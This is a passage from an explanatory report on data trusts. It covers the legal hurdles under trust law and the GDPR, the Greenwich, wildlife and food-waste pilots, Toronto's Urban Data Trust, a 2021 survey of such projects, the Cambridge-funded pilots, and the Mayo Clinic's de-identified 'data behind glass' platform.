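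The clause doesn't mention any beneficiaries, so the form has to supply them. If Ruth is the only beneficiary of her own rights, she can take them back whenever she likes. This makes it easy to leave, but it creates 60,000 small trusts, and each member can withdraw in the middle of a negotiation. If the beneficiaries are "the members listed in the register", the rights are pooled. But then Ruth's neighbour, who is also a member, has an interest in Ruth's right to see her receipts, and the terms must stop the trustee from showing him the receipts. A trust for "everyone affected by the use of the data" would probably fail, because nobody could say who belongs to that class.

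### Whether Ruth can transfer her rights

A good lawyer could quickly fix these problems, but transferring the rights is harder. To make someone else the trustee of her data rights, a person has to transfer them to that trustee, as she would with a house. McFarlane thinks a trustee could hold rights under the GDPR, because each right matches a duty that a company owes, but he calls it "a big 'if'" whether a person can assign them. Delacroix and Lawrence also count this among the most serious obstacles to their design.

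*Don King* does not remove this obstacle. Warren could not transfer his contracts, so he became the trustee of them himself. On that model, each of the 60,000 members, including Ruth, would keep their own rights and hold them on trust for the others. Lau and colleagues accept in a footnote that only the person to whom a purely personal right belongs can hold it on trust. A professional could act as "managing trustee" while Ruth remained the formal holder. The Ada Lovelace Institute seems to leave room for something like this when it describes people delegating their data rights "or the beneficial interest in those rights". The arrangement might work in theory, but Ruth joined a trust to have less to think about, and she would now owe fiduciary duties to the other 59,999 members.

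McFarlane compares the trustee of a data trust to the trustee of a bond issue. A company that borrows from thousands of investors usually promises one trustee that it will repay them, and the trustee enforces the promise for everyone. The investors do not have to transfer anything, because the company gives the right directly to the trustee. A supermarket could likewise sign a contract with Ruth's trustee, promising to answer requests about any member. The trustee would then hold a contractual right like the ones in the Telco example, whether or not rights under the GDPR are assignable. But the supermarket would have to agree, and it has little reason to until the trust has some bargaining power.

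### Acting as an agent under the GDPR

If Ruth cannot transfer her rights, she can still ask someone to use them for her. Article 80(1) of the GDPR is the regulation's main provision on representation, and it covers less than a data trust needs. A data subject may authorise a non-profit body to complain to the regulator for her, to challenge the regulator in court, and to take a company to court. The body must have public-interest aims and work in data protection, so a trust that seeks a financial return for its members would not qualify. It can also claim compensation for her where national law allows. (Lawyers disagree about whether the words "where provided for by Member State law" limit only compensation or the whole list.)

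Access, erasure and portability are not on the list, so a non-profit trustee could use Article 80 to complain that the supermarket had ignored Ruth's request, but not to make the request for her. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore want legislators to act. They think an EU country could do so without breaching EU law, because companies' obligations would stay the same. They add that a company or contractual scheme would have the same difficulty if it relied on someone else to exercise people's rights.

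New legislation may not be necessary, at least for access. Britain's data protection regulator tells organisations that a person may make an access request through someone else, often a solicitor, who must show evidence of authority. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, also accepts that people may make requests through representatives, subject to national rules. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further for particular industries by letting ministers require businesses to give a customer's data to a third party the customer has authorised.

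An agent is weaker than a trustee in some ways. Ruth can cancel the authority she has given at any time, and the company can insist on proof of it. The British regulator expects companies to consider each request in a batch separately, so the trustee would need 60,000 valid authorisations.

The same guidance also creates a problem for collective bargaining. A company may refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded", and one of the regulator's examples is a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. A trustee who promised to drop her members' requests if the supermarket improved its terms would come close to this. She could reply that her members do want the data, and that their rights are meant to secure better treatment. It would be safer to send the requests anyway and negotiate separately.

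California's privacy law expressly allows a consumer to use an "authorized agent" to ask a business to disclose her data, delete it or stop selling it. The business can require her signed permission and, for disclosure and deletion, can also ask her to prove her identity or confirm the permission herself. The agent may use her information only to carry out her requests, verify them and prevent fraud. These rules suit a service that deletes people's data for them better than they suit a data trust, because a trustee who collected members' data as their agent would need some other authority to pass it to researchers.

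### Consent in advance

Ruth may also want her trustee to agree to new uses of her data. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and informed, and the data subject can withdraw it at any time. One of the recitals relaxes this for science by letting people consent to an area of research before anyone can describe the individual studies, so Ruth can probably agree in advance to university research on diet and heart disease. A form allowing any use the trustee considers sensible would probably not count as specific consent. The regulation lets parents consent for young children who use online services, but it has no equivalent for adults who want to appoint someone to consent for them.

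"Bulk consent" remains contested, and a careful trustee would treat her members' advance instructions as limits on what she may approve. When researchers have another legal basis for using personal data, such as a task in the public interest, they don't need Ruth's consent under the GDPR, though they may still need her trustee's cooperation.

If the terms of a trust tell the trustee to use data for research and some of the people it describes withdraw their consent, her duty to use the data conflicts with her legal obligation to stop. Lau and colleagues argue that she must stop, because no trust can require its trustee to break the law. She must also delete data when the law requires it, although trustees normally have to preserve what they hold. Lau and colleagues compare her to the trustee of a house, who is bound, like any other owner, by the law against creating a nuisance.

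### Whether the trustee is a controller

A trustee with substantial control over how others use the data is probably a controller herself under the GDPR. If she only follows the instructions of the companies that supplied the data, she is more likely to be a processor, who handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer obligations. Lau and colleagues say that no general answer is possible, because her status depends on the terms of the trust, the contracts and what she actually does.

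Delacroix and Lawrence say that how a trust stores its data also matters, but a trustee may still be responsible for data that is left in place. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be a joint controller of data it cannot see. A trustee who chooses which studies may use the receipts could be a joint controller.

A trustee who exercises independent judgement for her members is probably a data controller rather than a processor. If so, members can send her access requests or complain about her to the regulator, which gives them some protection even if a court decides that the trust is invalid. Being a controller would also make the job more expensive and make the trustee liable for data protection mistakes as well as for disloyalty.

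Canadian law has no such division. Lau and colleagues explain that Canada's main privacy statute for businesses applies to "organisations" generally, so the trustee, the suppliers of the data and its users would each have to comply. They would normally need consent. There is an exception for research that cannot be done without the data, if obtaining consent is impracticable and the organisation tells the privacy commissioner first.

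### Charities and other jurisdictions

Reed and the firms set charitable trusts aside because they thought these would suit only a minority of data trusts. Lau and colleagues think this was hasty. Education is a charitable purpose, and useful research counts as education if it benefits the public and the results reach other people. It still counts if someone later makes money from the results. For example, English courts accepted the publisher of the law reports as a charity even though lawyers use the reports to earn their living.

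Lau and colleagues compare a charitable data trust to a library. The British Trust for Ornithology could give a charity access to the sightings that birdwatchers have sent in, and the charity could let researchers use them on suitable terms. For health research this is the safest legal route in England, but people who take it are no longer beneficiaries in law and generally cannot sue the trustees, so they have to rely on the Attorney General or the charity regulator. A charity also cannot pursue private purposes, so it could not set out to get Ruth a better deal from her supermarket.

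A trust for a purpose that is neither charitable nor for identifiable people, such as "fair use of shopping data", is generally invalid in England. Some other jurisdictions allow such trusts. McFarlane mentions the Cayman Islands, and Jersey permits them if the terms appoint an "enforcer" to hold the trustee to the purpose. Jersey also has foundations, which are separate legal entities run by a council under a guardian's supervision. Britain has joined the Hague Trusts Convention, so an English court can recognise a foreign trust of this kind. But the Convention does not cover the transfer of assets into the trust, so if a GDPR right is not assignable, choosing Jersey law for the trust will not make it assignable.

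The assets of a Quebec trust form a separate fund dedicated to a purpose. The fund does not belong to the settlor, the trustee or the beneficiary, so the trust does not depend on the English idea of ownership. Lau and colleagues note that the fund can contain only "patrimonial" rights, which are economic rights, unlike the right to vote. Contractual access to a database should qualify. A person's own privacy rights probably do not, because Quebec's Civil Code treats privacy as a right that its holder cannot give away. Despite its flexible trust law, Quebec may therefore suit the 2019 design less well than England, where the courts have distinguished between these kinds of rights less systematically.

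In Germany and Italy, ordinary property rights apply only to physical things. Delacroix and Lawrence do not think this rules out data trusts, because civil-law countries have other legal roles that perform many of a trustee's functions. The founders of a German data trust would have to use those roles and could not simply rely on the English case *Don King*.

### No test case yet

No court appears to have ruled on whether a data trust is valid. Neither the decisions in this dispute nor the cases on the 2025 Act that Vora describes concerned a data trust.

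A test case would probably begin with a company that refused a trustee's request because, it argued, the rights still belonged to the members. But the trustee could avoid the argument by asking her members to sign ordinary authorisations and sending the request again as their agent. Most trustees would surely do that rather than pay for an appeal, so courts may not decide for a long time whether the rights can be assigned.

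## Early trials in Britain, Jersey and Toronto

Courts have had little chance to rule on data trusts because most attempts to build one ended before the trust opened. Hardly any trustees ever served, so these attempts are poor evidence of whether trustees would be loyal, but they are more useful for learning what a data trust needs before it can start. Lack of money and a vague purpose held projects back at least as often as legal obstacles did.

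### Three pilots in four months

The Open Data Institute ran the first three British trials between December 2018 and 31 March 2019. According to its announcement of the results, the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence funded the trials on wildlife crime and food waste, and Innovate UK, a state agency, funded the one in Greenwich. The trials were generally called pilots, but the institute thought of them as "alphas", a software term for rough early versions that test an idea. Four months was a short time to choose a legal form, win over data suppliers and appoint trustees, and none of the pilots got that far.

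The Greenwich pilot brought together the borough council and the Greater London Authority, the capital's regional government. It looked at data from parking and from a block of council housing. The parking data included readings from sensors that show whether coach bays and spaces for electric cars are free, along with commercially sensitive figures from car clubs and suppliers of charging points. In the housing block, sensors would monitor and control a new communal heating system. People interviewed for the pilot pointed out that energy readings can reveal when somebody is out.

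The Institute asked Involve, a charity that specialises in public participation, to work out how a Greenwich data trust should make decisions. Burall, Lansdell and Prior, in *Greater London Authority/Royal Borough of Greenwich data trust pilot*, describe a workshop at which 15 Londoners, each paid £85, discussed the idea in groups of five. Fifteen people cannot represent London, as Burall and colleagues acknowledge, but their views were fairly specific:

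- They did not trust councils or the government to run a data trust, which was awkward for a pilot whose partners were a council and the Greater London Authority.
- They found the heating sensors more invasive than the parking sensors, because the heating sensors were inside people's homes.
- They would accept sharing for a public benefit if somebody showed them the benefit afterwards. They cared less about getting money for themselves.
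- They wanted to know, almost in real time, who was using the data and why, and to be able to opt out.
- They did not especially want to make the decisions. They preferred competent, trained people whom the public had "voted in".

The last answer is fairly encouraging for data trusts, which assume that most people would rather appoint someone to make decisions about their data than take part themselves. But the public had little time to influence the trust. The partners met to design it on 5 March, held the workshop on 15 March, and met again to review the findings on 20 March.

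Burall and colleagues concluded that nobody had made clear what problem the trust was meant to solve. The partners had concentrated on installing the sensors and had asked residents where parking spaces should go rather than whether to collect the data. They had not decided whether the council, the Greater London Authority or both would be responsible for the trust. The pilot ended with recommendations for next steps.

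### Elephants and leftovers

For the wildlife pilot, the Institute worked with WILDLABS Tech Hub, which develops technology for conservation. The Open Data Institute lists two possible uses. One was to pool photographs of animals and animal products to train an algorithm that could help border officers recognise illegal goods. The other was to pool pictures from camera traps and recordings from acoustic sensors to train software that raises an alarm in real time. According to the OECD, the researchers consulted eighteen senior people from law enforcement, border agencies, technology companies, governments, science and conservation.

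The first use looked promising. The images belonged to researchers and conservation groups around the world, and the Institute thought a trustee could help where academics collecting data for research and app developers wanted different things. For the second use, Bunting and Lansdell (2019) report in *Designing decision making processes for data trusts* that the immediate opportunity was simpler. Cloud companies could host the data for free as open data, and it was unclear whether a trust would add anything.

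WILDLABS wanted to go ahead and said it was looking for new funds. When the Institute published its findings, its chief executive, Jeni Tennison, also said the wildlife project, one of the three pilots, needed money for its next phase.

The food waste pilot involved WRAP, a British non-profit that works on waste. Manufacturers and retailers measure food waste in different ways, which makes it hard to follow through a supply chain. The Open Data Institute wanted to find out what would persuade companies to share their figures, and to design a legal structure that other countries could copy. Several schemes for sharing such data already existed in Britain. Bunting and Lansdell say the pilot could not establish whether the benefits of a trust would outweigh its costs and risks. One interviewee thought a trust might make agreements easier to set up, but did not know "whether it would materially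 change the outcomes".

Neither of these pilots had much to do with data subjects, because data about elephants and supermarkets' records of discarded food are not personal data. Both needed a way for organisations to share data on agreed terms, which is close to what Hall and Pesenti had meant by a data trust in 2017. Delacroix and Lawrence's design remained untested.

### Why the pilots left trust law behind

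After the pilots, the Open Data Institute stated that "data trusts are not legal trusts", partly because its lawyers had advised that data cannot be trust property. The pilots suggest another reason, which would have applied whatever the lawyers had advised.

Many of the organisations that might have supplied data wanted to control exactly what others did with it. Bunting and Lansdell observe that this conflicts with the trustee's need for discretion, because nobody can predict every use of a dataset or get everyone to agree to each one. They think discretion matters most where a trust has many participants with different incentives, since the trustee may have to protect the smaller ones. A supplier that insists on approving every use does not really want a trustee, and is better suited to an ordinary contract or a company that the suppliers own jointly.

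So the move away from trust law made sense for these projects, but it is weak evidence on whether trust law would suit patients or shoppers. Greenwich lacked an agreed purpose, the food companies lacked a clear benefit, and the wildlife groups lacked money. The law did not stop any of the three pilots. Bunting and Lansdell think all three ran some risk of developing the technology before anyone had defined the need for it.

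The Institute nevertheless reported "huge demand" for data trusts from organisations around the world. It had found a lot of interest, but "demand" usually implies a willingness to pay.

### Toronto's Urban Data Trust

While the British pilots were under way, a far larger project in Canada made data trusts better known and more controversial. In October 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, announced that it would work with Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, to redevelop a site on the city's waterfront. The 12-acre site, called Quayside, would become a neighbourhood full of sensors. Residents soon asked who would control the data, and a year later the company proposed a "civic data trust" to control it.

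Sidewalk Labs invented a category, "urban data", to define what this body would govern. It covered data collected in the city's physical space, including streets, parks, shops, lobbies and some parts of private buildings, whether or not the data identified anyone. A camera that counts pedestrians would produce urban data. An app those pedestrians had signed up to would produce "transaction data", which fell outside the scheme. The body would therefore not have governed much of what a technology company normally learns about people.

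Anyone who wanted to collect urban data, including Sidewalk Labs, would have had to submit an assessment of the purpose, benefits and risks. The trust would then have approved or refused the application. By June 2019, when the company published its full plan, the body had become the Urban Data Trust, a non-profit whose five-member board would have had an expert on data or privacy and one representative each from the community, the public sector, universities and Canadian business. The company said the body would not be a trust in the legal sense. It would have licensed other people's sensors, much like a planning committee, and residents would not have been beneficiaries who could sue it for disloyalty.

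The critics had different objections. Bianca Wylie, who campaigns for open government, thought that elected governments should write the city's rules on data, not a company hoping to do business with the city. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued that "urban data" fitted badly with Canadian law, which treats personal information differently from other information and public bodies differently from companies. Anna Artyushina saw the trust as a way of turning residents' data into an asset for business. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser to the company in October 2018. She had wanted every organisation to remove identifying details as soon as it collected data, but the company said it could not guarantee this because the trust would decide.

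Sean McDonald, a lawyer, had promoted civic trusts before Sidewalk Labs took up the idea, but in an essay published by the Global Solutions Initiative he complained that "large, well-financed interests trying to maximize data sharing" were shaping the debate. He still thought that trusts could serve the public, but warned that they "can be designed to be democratic, autocratic or plutocratic". What a trust achieves depends largely on who writes its terms, and in Toronto the first draft was written by Sidewalk Labs, whose sensors the trust would regulate.

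Sidewalk Labs replied that it would not sell personal information or use it for advertising, and that it would need the trust's approval like everyone else. This did not persuade its opponents. Burall and colleagues, who studied the project as a warning for Greenwich, say leaked documents made matters worse by suggesting the company had plans for 350 acres instead of 12. A campaign called #BlockSidewalk began in early 2019.

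In October 2019 Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto agreed to drop the Urban Data Trust and the term "urban data", and to leave data oversight to public bodies and existing law. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. The trust had been gone for six months by then, although people sometimes describe the project's end as the failure of a data trust. The trust failed because too few people accepted the company's right to design it, and neither better legal drafting nor a larger budget would have changed that.

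### Looking for a working data trust in 2021

By 2021 there was enough activity for a survey, which the Aapti Institute, an Indian research body, and the Open Data Institute carried out for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) between August and October. They sent it to around 100 people, advertised it on social media and in newsletters, and asked respondents to pass it on. Of the 45 who replied, 22 were building or running projects and 23 were experts. Nearly three-quarters worked in Europe, many of them in Britain.

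The survey asked the practitioners which of six functions their projects performed, such as pooling data, negotiating its use and binding trustees with fiduciary duties. Seven said that they performed all six. The researchers then looked at each of the seven:

- One had not given its name.
- Two, PLACE and the Donate your Data Foundation, were not yet active.
- Two, Sightline Innovation and PolyPoly, made technology for data trusts.
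- One, DataYogi, preferred not to call itself a data trust.
- The last, Worker Info Exchange, was active and helped gig workers to get hold of data about their work. The researchers could not find clear evidence that it had trustees or that anyone owed its members a fiduciary duty. When they asked, the organisation agreed that it did not yet meet the definition, and said that it was exploring whether it could.

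That left no working data trusts. The sample was small and self-selected, so the survey cannot prove that none existed, but people who answer a survey about data trusts are the most likely to know of one. Several of the experts were getting impatient, and some said the idea had become "somewhat of a fantasy".

The experts' answers also suggest that practitioners overstated what their own projects did. Two-thirds of the experts had often seen projects pool data, but they had rarely seen projects perform any of the other five functions.

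Hardly any of these projects had tried to use trust law, so legal obstacles had defeated few of them. Only one respondent mentioned looking into it. Most projects were limited companies, foundations or non-profits. Some used a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, to avoid needing trustees. The law did, however, limit what members could pool. A review of 11 jurisdictions, which GPAI published alongside the survey, found that Canada, Australia and South Korea had yet to recognise a clear right of data portability.

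Since no data trust was available to study, the researchers chose three other organisations that were already sharing data. Driver's Seat, the drivers' cooperative, reserved at least 51% of its board seats and 51% of its profits for workers, and its board decided whom to sell data to. Open Humans, an American non-profit with 12,364 members, let each member decide about each research project. MIDATA, a Swiss health cooperative, also asked people for consent project by project. All three seem to have worked reasonably well. Only Driver's Seat made decisions on its members' behalf, as a data trust would.

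### Who pays

The most detailed figures for the cost of a data trust come from Greenwich, and they cover only consultation with the public and other interested parties. Burall and colleagues estimated that consultation would cost £120,000 to £220,000 while the partners set up the trust over six to twelve months, and then £20,000 to £70,000 a year. Each unusual decision that needed its own consultation might add £5,000 to £20,000. Consultation for setting up the trust and running it for five years would therefore cost £220,000 to £570,000, excluding unusual decisions. That total also excludes lawyers, secure computers, insurance and the trustees.

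These are rough estimates from people who organise consultations for a living, and a simpler trust could manage with less. UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential* reports that the Open Data Institute also found it hard to estimate the effort needed to build and run a trust, because too many factors were unpredictable.

The cost per member depends on how many members a trust has. Ruth's invented trust had 60,000, so the annual consultation would cost each of them between 33p and £1.17. Half of the projects in the 2021 survey had 1,000 members or fewer. In a trust with 1,000 members, the same consultation would cost each of them between £20 and £70 a year. For comparison, the MIDATA cooperative charged each new member a one-off fee of 40 Swiss francs, and seems to have relied mainly on grants and private investment.

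A small data trust therefore needs a sponsor, and most of the projects in the survey relied on philanthropy, public money or private investment. Only a quarter described any earned income, which came from membership fees or from selling analysis or access to data. Driver's Seat was an exception, as its only revenue at the time came from selling aggregated data and insights to public authorities for transport planning.

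Pinsent Masons, one of the law firms that had advised on the pilots, noted that the pilots had focused on a not-for-profit model and had not settled who would cover the long-term costs. This led some people to ask whether data trusts should be allowed to make a profit. If a trust's owners earned more each time it approved a request, the trust would have the conflict of interest that Delacroix and Lawrence wanted to avoid.

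Grants avoid this conflict, but they run out. They also tend to pay for designing a trust rather than running one, which may partly explain why so many projects have produced a report without appointing trustees.

### Cycling in Jersey

Jersey is well suited to testing a data trust that is also a trust in law, because its law allows trusts for a purpose and the island has many professional trustees. Digital Jersey, an agency that promotes the island's technology industry, ran a trial called LifeCycle, in which cyclists fitted their bicycles with smart lights that recorded data about their journeys. A highways department can use such data to find where the road surface is bad or where riders keep braking hard. The data is also personal, because most rides begin or end at somebody's home.

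To be a legal trust, LifeCycle would have needed trustees who held something definite, such as a contractual right to the readings from the lights. It is unclear whether it had such trustees or a trust deed, so it would be rash to cite it as the first data trust in law. It is also unclear how many cyclists took part. LifeCycle is separate from the possible data trust for cycling in London, which GPAI assessed only as an idea in a study of data trusts and climate change.

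### The Data Trusts Initiative

Delacroix and Lawrence were able to test their 2019 proposal through the Data Trusts Initiative. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the initiative with a donation, according to *Data Trusts Initiative*, a page by ML@CL, Lawrence's research group at Cambridge. The University of Cambridge announced research grants in December 2020. In July 2021 it called for pilot projects to test the bottom-up model, and three followed.

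The first trial was in Brixham, a small fishing town in Devon. Gardner (2022) describes a plan to ask residents how data could help with the environment, health, wellbeing and the town's efforts to cut carbon emissions. The organisers hoped to make the community better able to use and share data in ways that benefit local people and organisations.

This approach began with the people, as a bottom-up trust should, but left open which data the trust would manage. Burall and colleagues had concluded from Greenwich that the public would more readily support a trust that tackled a specific problem than one defined by a place. A narrow purpose also makes the trustee's job easier. If a trust exists to reduce heating bills, its trustee can tell fairly quickly whether a request fits that purpose. A trustee for the general good of Brixham would have to decide between the fishing fleet and the marine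 conservationists, who could both claim to be acting for the town.

The second pilot involved Born in Scotland, a study based at the University of Edinburgh that follows a large number of pregnancies during the 2020s and the children born from them. The University of Warwick's *Born In Scotland Data Trust* lists the study and the Association for Young People's Health as partners in the pilot. Jessica Bell, who led the pilot, hoped that a data trust could give participants a larger role and better safeguards while supporting research into pregnancy and childhood.

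A trust suits this kind of study in one respect, because the children cannot consent when it begins. Like the aunt in the earlier example, a trustee could owe loyalty to each child from the start and answer to them when they grew up.

But health studies already have other ways to govern their data. The University of Warwick's *About the Project* explains that a university or hospital usually runs such a study, or else a charity or company set up for it, or a special body created by law. A data trust has to offer participants something that these do not, without slowing down the research. In July 2023, more than a year after the pilot's launch, the team was still examining how the model might work in health research, according to the University of Warwick's *Research Outputs*. The pilot was some way from having a trustee manage the records of Scottish babies.

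### The million patients who opted out

The third pilot, the General Practice Data Trust, grew out of public opposition to a new system for sharing family doctors' records, which the authorities in England announced in May 2021. The system would have covered about 55 million people, replaced names and other direct identifiers with codes, and treated patients as consenting unless they opted out. More than a million people quickly opted out, and the government paused the programme.

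*Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) reports on the pilot, which researchers at the University of Manchester led. They investigated why people opted out and considered whether a data trust could offer patients a better choice. People who had opted out were a sensible group to start with. By filling in a form to keep their records out of a national database, they had shown more interest in the matter than most people ever will, and they may object to the terms of the scheme rather than to medical research itself.

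The legal form Redhead and colleagues considered was a charitable incorporated organisation, an English charity with its own legal personality. It can sign contracts and employ people in its own name, so its trustees do not have to do so personally. This form also avoids the question of whether patients can transfer their rights under the GDPR, since the charity could receive data under a contract or with patients' consent.

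As with other charities, patients generally could not sue the trustees. Those who opted out because they did not trust the authorities with their records would therefore have to rely on another public authority to supervise the trustees. The charity could reduce this problem by making patients members and letting them vote for the trustees.

Recruitment would be harder, because the national scheme had included everyone who did not opt out, whereas a voluntary data trust includes only people who sign up. Even if a million people who had opted out all joined, the trust would cover less than 2% of the 55 million patients. That could still be a very large research database, but its members would differ from other patients in ways that matter to researchers, including their attitudes to sharing their records.

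The Cambridge team was still hopeful in early 2023. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) describes the pilots as moving data trusts "from theory to practice", and expresses the hope that more people will take part if researchers explain how they will use the data and ask for permission differently. The million opt-outs are some evidence for this, since the government changed the system first and then had to ask patients what they wanted.

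## The Mayo Clinic's clinical data trust

The Mayo Clinic, a non-profit hospital group based in Rochester, Minnesota, started building what it called a data trust more than a decade before the British pilots. It already had millions of patients' records, whereas the General Practice Data Trust had to find patients who were willing to join. Mayo now lets outside companies train AI on a version of its records without asking the patients.

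### The Enterprise Data Trust

Mayo began work on its Enterprise Data Trust in 2005 because its data was scattered. HealthExec's *Clinical Data Repositories* describes about 800 registries at Mayo, each with its own purpose, and perhaps half a dozen data warehouses, which are large databases that combine copies of records from many computer systems. Many of the registries held the same laboratory results and prescriptions. Christopher Chute, who had founded Mayo's division of biomedical informatics, thought the clinic should look after such data "well and once", and the project concentrated on merging the warehouses.

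*The Enterprise Data Trust at Mayo Clinic* (Chute, Beck and colleagues, 2010) describes the trust as a collection of data from patient care, research, education and administration. To combine the data, Mayo needed a shared vocabulary, a shared data model and a catalogue of what each item meant. If one department writes "heart attack" and another writes "MI", a search for heart attacks has to find both. Mayo used the system to study how cancer trials were recruiting patients, record infections in the same way at every site and produce management reports, according to a passage of the paper quoted in *The Mayo Clinic*, a page by EWSolutions, a consultancy that worked on the project.

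Mayo governed the data itself, through a programme within its wider information management. Authorised users could search for groups of patients who might suit a study, or retrieve totals. The system verified users' identities and logged their searches for auditors. *Using Linked Data for Mining Drug-Drug Interactions in Electronic Health Records* describes a related Mayo warehouse where investigators, study staff and data specialists could search millions of patient records without knowing how to program.

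The Enterprise Data Trust was Mayo's own data warehouse, not a legal trust. Chute and colleagues define it in nearly the same words that the computer scientist Bill Inmon used to define a data warehouse, and Chute told HealthExec that it worked no differently from any other repository or warehouse. The word "trust" referred to patients' confidence in the clinic, and the paper writes of respect for "the trust imparted by our patients".

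### Google and the second copy

In September 2019 Mayo announced a ten-year partnership with Google, which would store Mayo's records and supply AI tools and engineers. Med City Beat noted at the time that neither side disclosed the financial terms. The National Academy of Medicine's *Case Study* (2022), which draws on interviews with two Mayo executives, compares the arrangement to renting a storage unit. Google owns the building, but Mayo holds the key to the unit, so Google cannot combine patients' records with their data from Gmail or Maps. Mayo said in 2020, however, that a few Google employees might see identifiable records when a research task made it impractical to remove the identifiers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Mayo Clinic manages patient data privacy, consent in licensing deals*.

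Mayo keeps two copies of its data in this cloud. It uses an identified copy for its own operations, and outsiders can work on a de-identified copy with Mayo's permission. A new division, Mayo Clinic Platform, runs the business of giving outsiders access.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on the privacy of medical records, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify data. They can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and most dates, provided they do not know that the remaining data would identify someone. Or an expert can determine that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is very small. Mayo found that a combination of harmless details could still identify a patient, so it adopted a stricter test, under which each record must match at least ten people in the database. An outside expert then certified the result.

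De-identifying lists of diagnoses and test results took Mayo from January to April 2020. Doctors' notes took until August and were much harder to de-identify, because a note might refer to a patient as "this senator" or as the star quarterback of a particular team.

Outsiders work on the second copy in a *secure enclave*, a controlled computing environment where they can analyse data or train models without taking the data away. Mayo calls this "data behind glass".

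### Partners and numbers

nference, an AI firm with which Mayo has a 12-year relationship, was one of the first companies behind the glass. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Discovering Hidden Treasure Within EHR Data* credits nference's software with de-identifying the records. The firm also sells analysis, and Mayo Clinic's *Mayo, nference expand relationship to increase access to data-derived insights* says its customers, including drug and medical device makers, can use the de-identified data. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Mayo, nference, and data-driven dedication* (2022) reports that there is also a Mayo-branded version of nference's analysis tool. The outside expert's certificate is an important check because the company that helps remove identifying details also has customers who want the data to be as detailed as possible.

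Other hospitals have joined through a network called Connect. Each member keeps its records in its own systems and converts them to a common format, so that a researcher can ask all of them the same question and get a combined answer. *Mayo Clinic and Einstein Hospital Israelita Partner to Expand Mayo Clinic Platform_Connect* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the network has eight health systems in seven countries, including hospitals in Brazil, Israel, Kenya and South Korea.

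Mayo's figures for all this data measure quite different things:

- **54 million patients.** Farrugia, in *Rearchitecting Healthcare Data for More Cures*, gives this as the number of "de-identified patient lives" on the Platform in June 2026. Gianrico Farrugia is Mayo's chief executive. A year earlier, Hull (2025), in *Fast-Tracking Cures*, had put the number of records at 32 million. Most of these people are probably patients of other hospitals, since Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Mini-review of clinical data service platforms in the era of artificial intelligence*, found data on just over 10 million patients in the Platform's dataset.
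- **100 petabytes of records.** A petabyte is a million gigabytes. This is the total for Mayo's health records, and about 28 petabytes were de-identified by February 2026, according to MedCity News' *COO of Mayo Clinic Platform Believes De-identified Data Leads to Loss of Utility*. In HealthTech's *Q&A* (2026), published in June, the same executive said that the Platform had 36 petabytes, presumably the de-identified part. A single scan takes up far more space than years of notes, so these totals reveal little about the number of patients.
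- **6.6 million samples.** These are blood, plasma, tissue and the like from more than 219,000 patients, which Farrugia says Mayo has brought together in one digital system.

Mayo is also moving into larger projects. In June 2026 it announced that it would use its de-identified data to build a healthcare AI model with Microsoft. Mayo will own the model, and Microsoft plans to offer it through its cloud service, according to IoT M2M Council's *Microsoft and Mayo Clinic develop AI healthcare model*. In September, Taylor (2026) reported in *Mayo Clinic, Thermo Fisher partner to create biomedical database* that Mayo and Thermo Fisher, a maker of laboratory equipment, were forming a company called Precure to produce molecular data on a large scale.

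### Training a heart model behind the glass

Suppose a fictional start-up, Pulseworth, wants to train a model that recognises a weak heart from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mayo Clinic's Healthy Model for AI Success* reports that Mayo researchers have built such a model and that US regulators have cleared it for sale by Anumana, a Mayo spin-off. The steps below combine descriptions that Mayo and others published in different years.

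Pulseworth applies to Accelerate, Mayo's programme for start-ups. Mayo Clinic Platform lists the stages as an application, an interview about the business and the data it needs, a project proposal, a decision and a contract. One Table, a committee that reports to Mayo's board of governors, reviews requests for data, but nobody asks the patients for permission to use their heart tracings.

By this time Mayo has de-identified the data. Pulseworth needs each ECG together with an ultrasound scan of the same heart, because the model learns from the scan which tracings came from weak hearts. The two must therefore stay linked after Mayo removes the patient's name. Mayo can keep them linked by replacing the patient's number with a code and shifting all the dates in the record by the same amount.

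Pulseworth's engineers then log in to a workspace that Mayo controls. Under the rules in Mayo Clinic Platform's 2023 white paper, *Data Behind Glass*, Mayo checks their code before they can use it. They may not copy records out or combine them with other data, but they may look at individual de-identified records. A reader is more likely to recognise a patient from a single unusual history than from a table of averages. But in February 2026 Maneesh Goyal, the Platform's chief operating officer, told MedCity News that "no individual patient record is visible". Mayo may have tightened the rule since 2023, or Goyal may have been simplifying.

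The engineers can take away summary figures if they cover enough patients and Mayo has reviewed them. According to the executives the National Academy of Medicine interviewed, the engineers can also take the finished model. Mayo can close Pulseworth's account the next day, but taking back what the model has learned from the tracings is much harder.

Pulseworth can also test its model on records at other Connect hospitals. According to the white paper, the hospitals do not see the model and Pulseworth does not see the records. Pulseworth receives a report on how well the model performed.

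Pulseworth earns money if hospitals buy its product. Mayo gives start-ups data and advice in return for shares, or a right to shares later, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Mayo Clinic launches AI startup program to help early-stage companies get market-ready*. Drug companies that use another part of the Platform pay a subscription. The patients receive none of this money, though some may eventually get an earlier diagnosis.

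Pulseworth would be one of many such companies. Pennic (2026), in *Mayo Clinic Platform Accelerate Launches Multiyear Pathway for 12 Clinical AI Startups*, reports that Accelerate has supported over 130 companies since 2022, most of them for 30 weeks, and that 12 now have multiyear access to data.

The enclave is an improvement on Mayo's earlier data sharing. In 2016 Mayo agreed to supply AliveCor, which makes portable heart monitors, with more than 2.8 million ECGs taken over 20 years, and it bought a stake in the company the following year. Once a company has the files, a hospital has to rely on the contract and the company's honesty.

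### What de-identification costs

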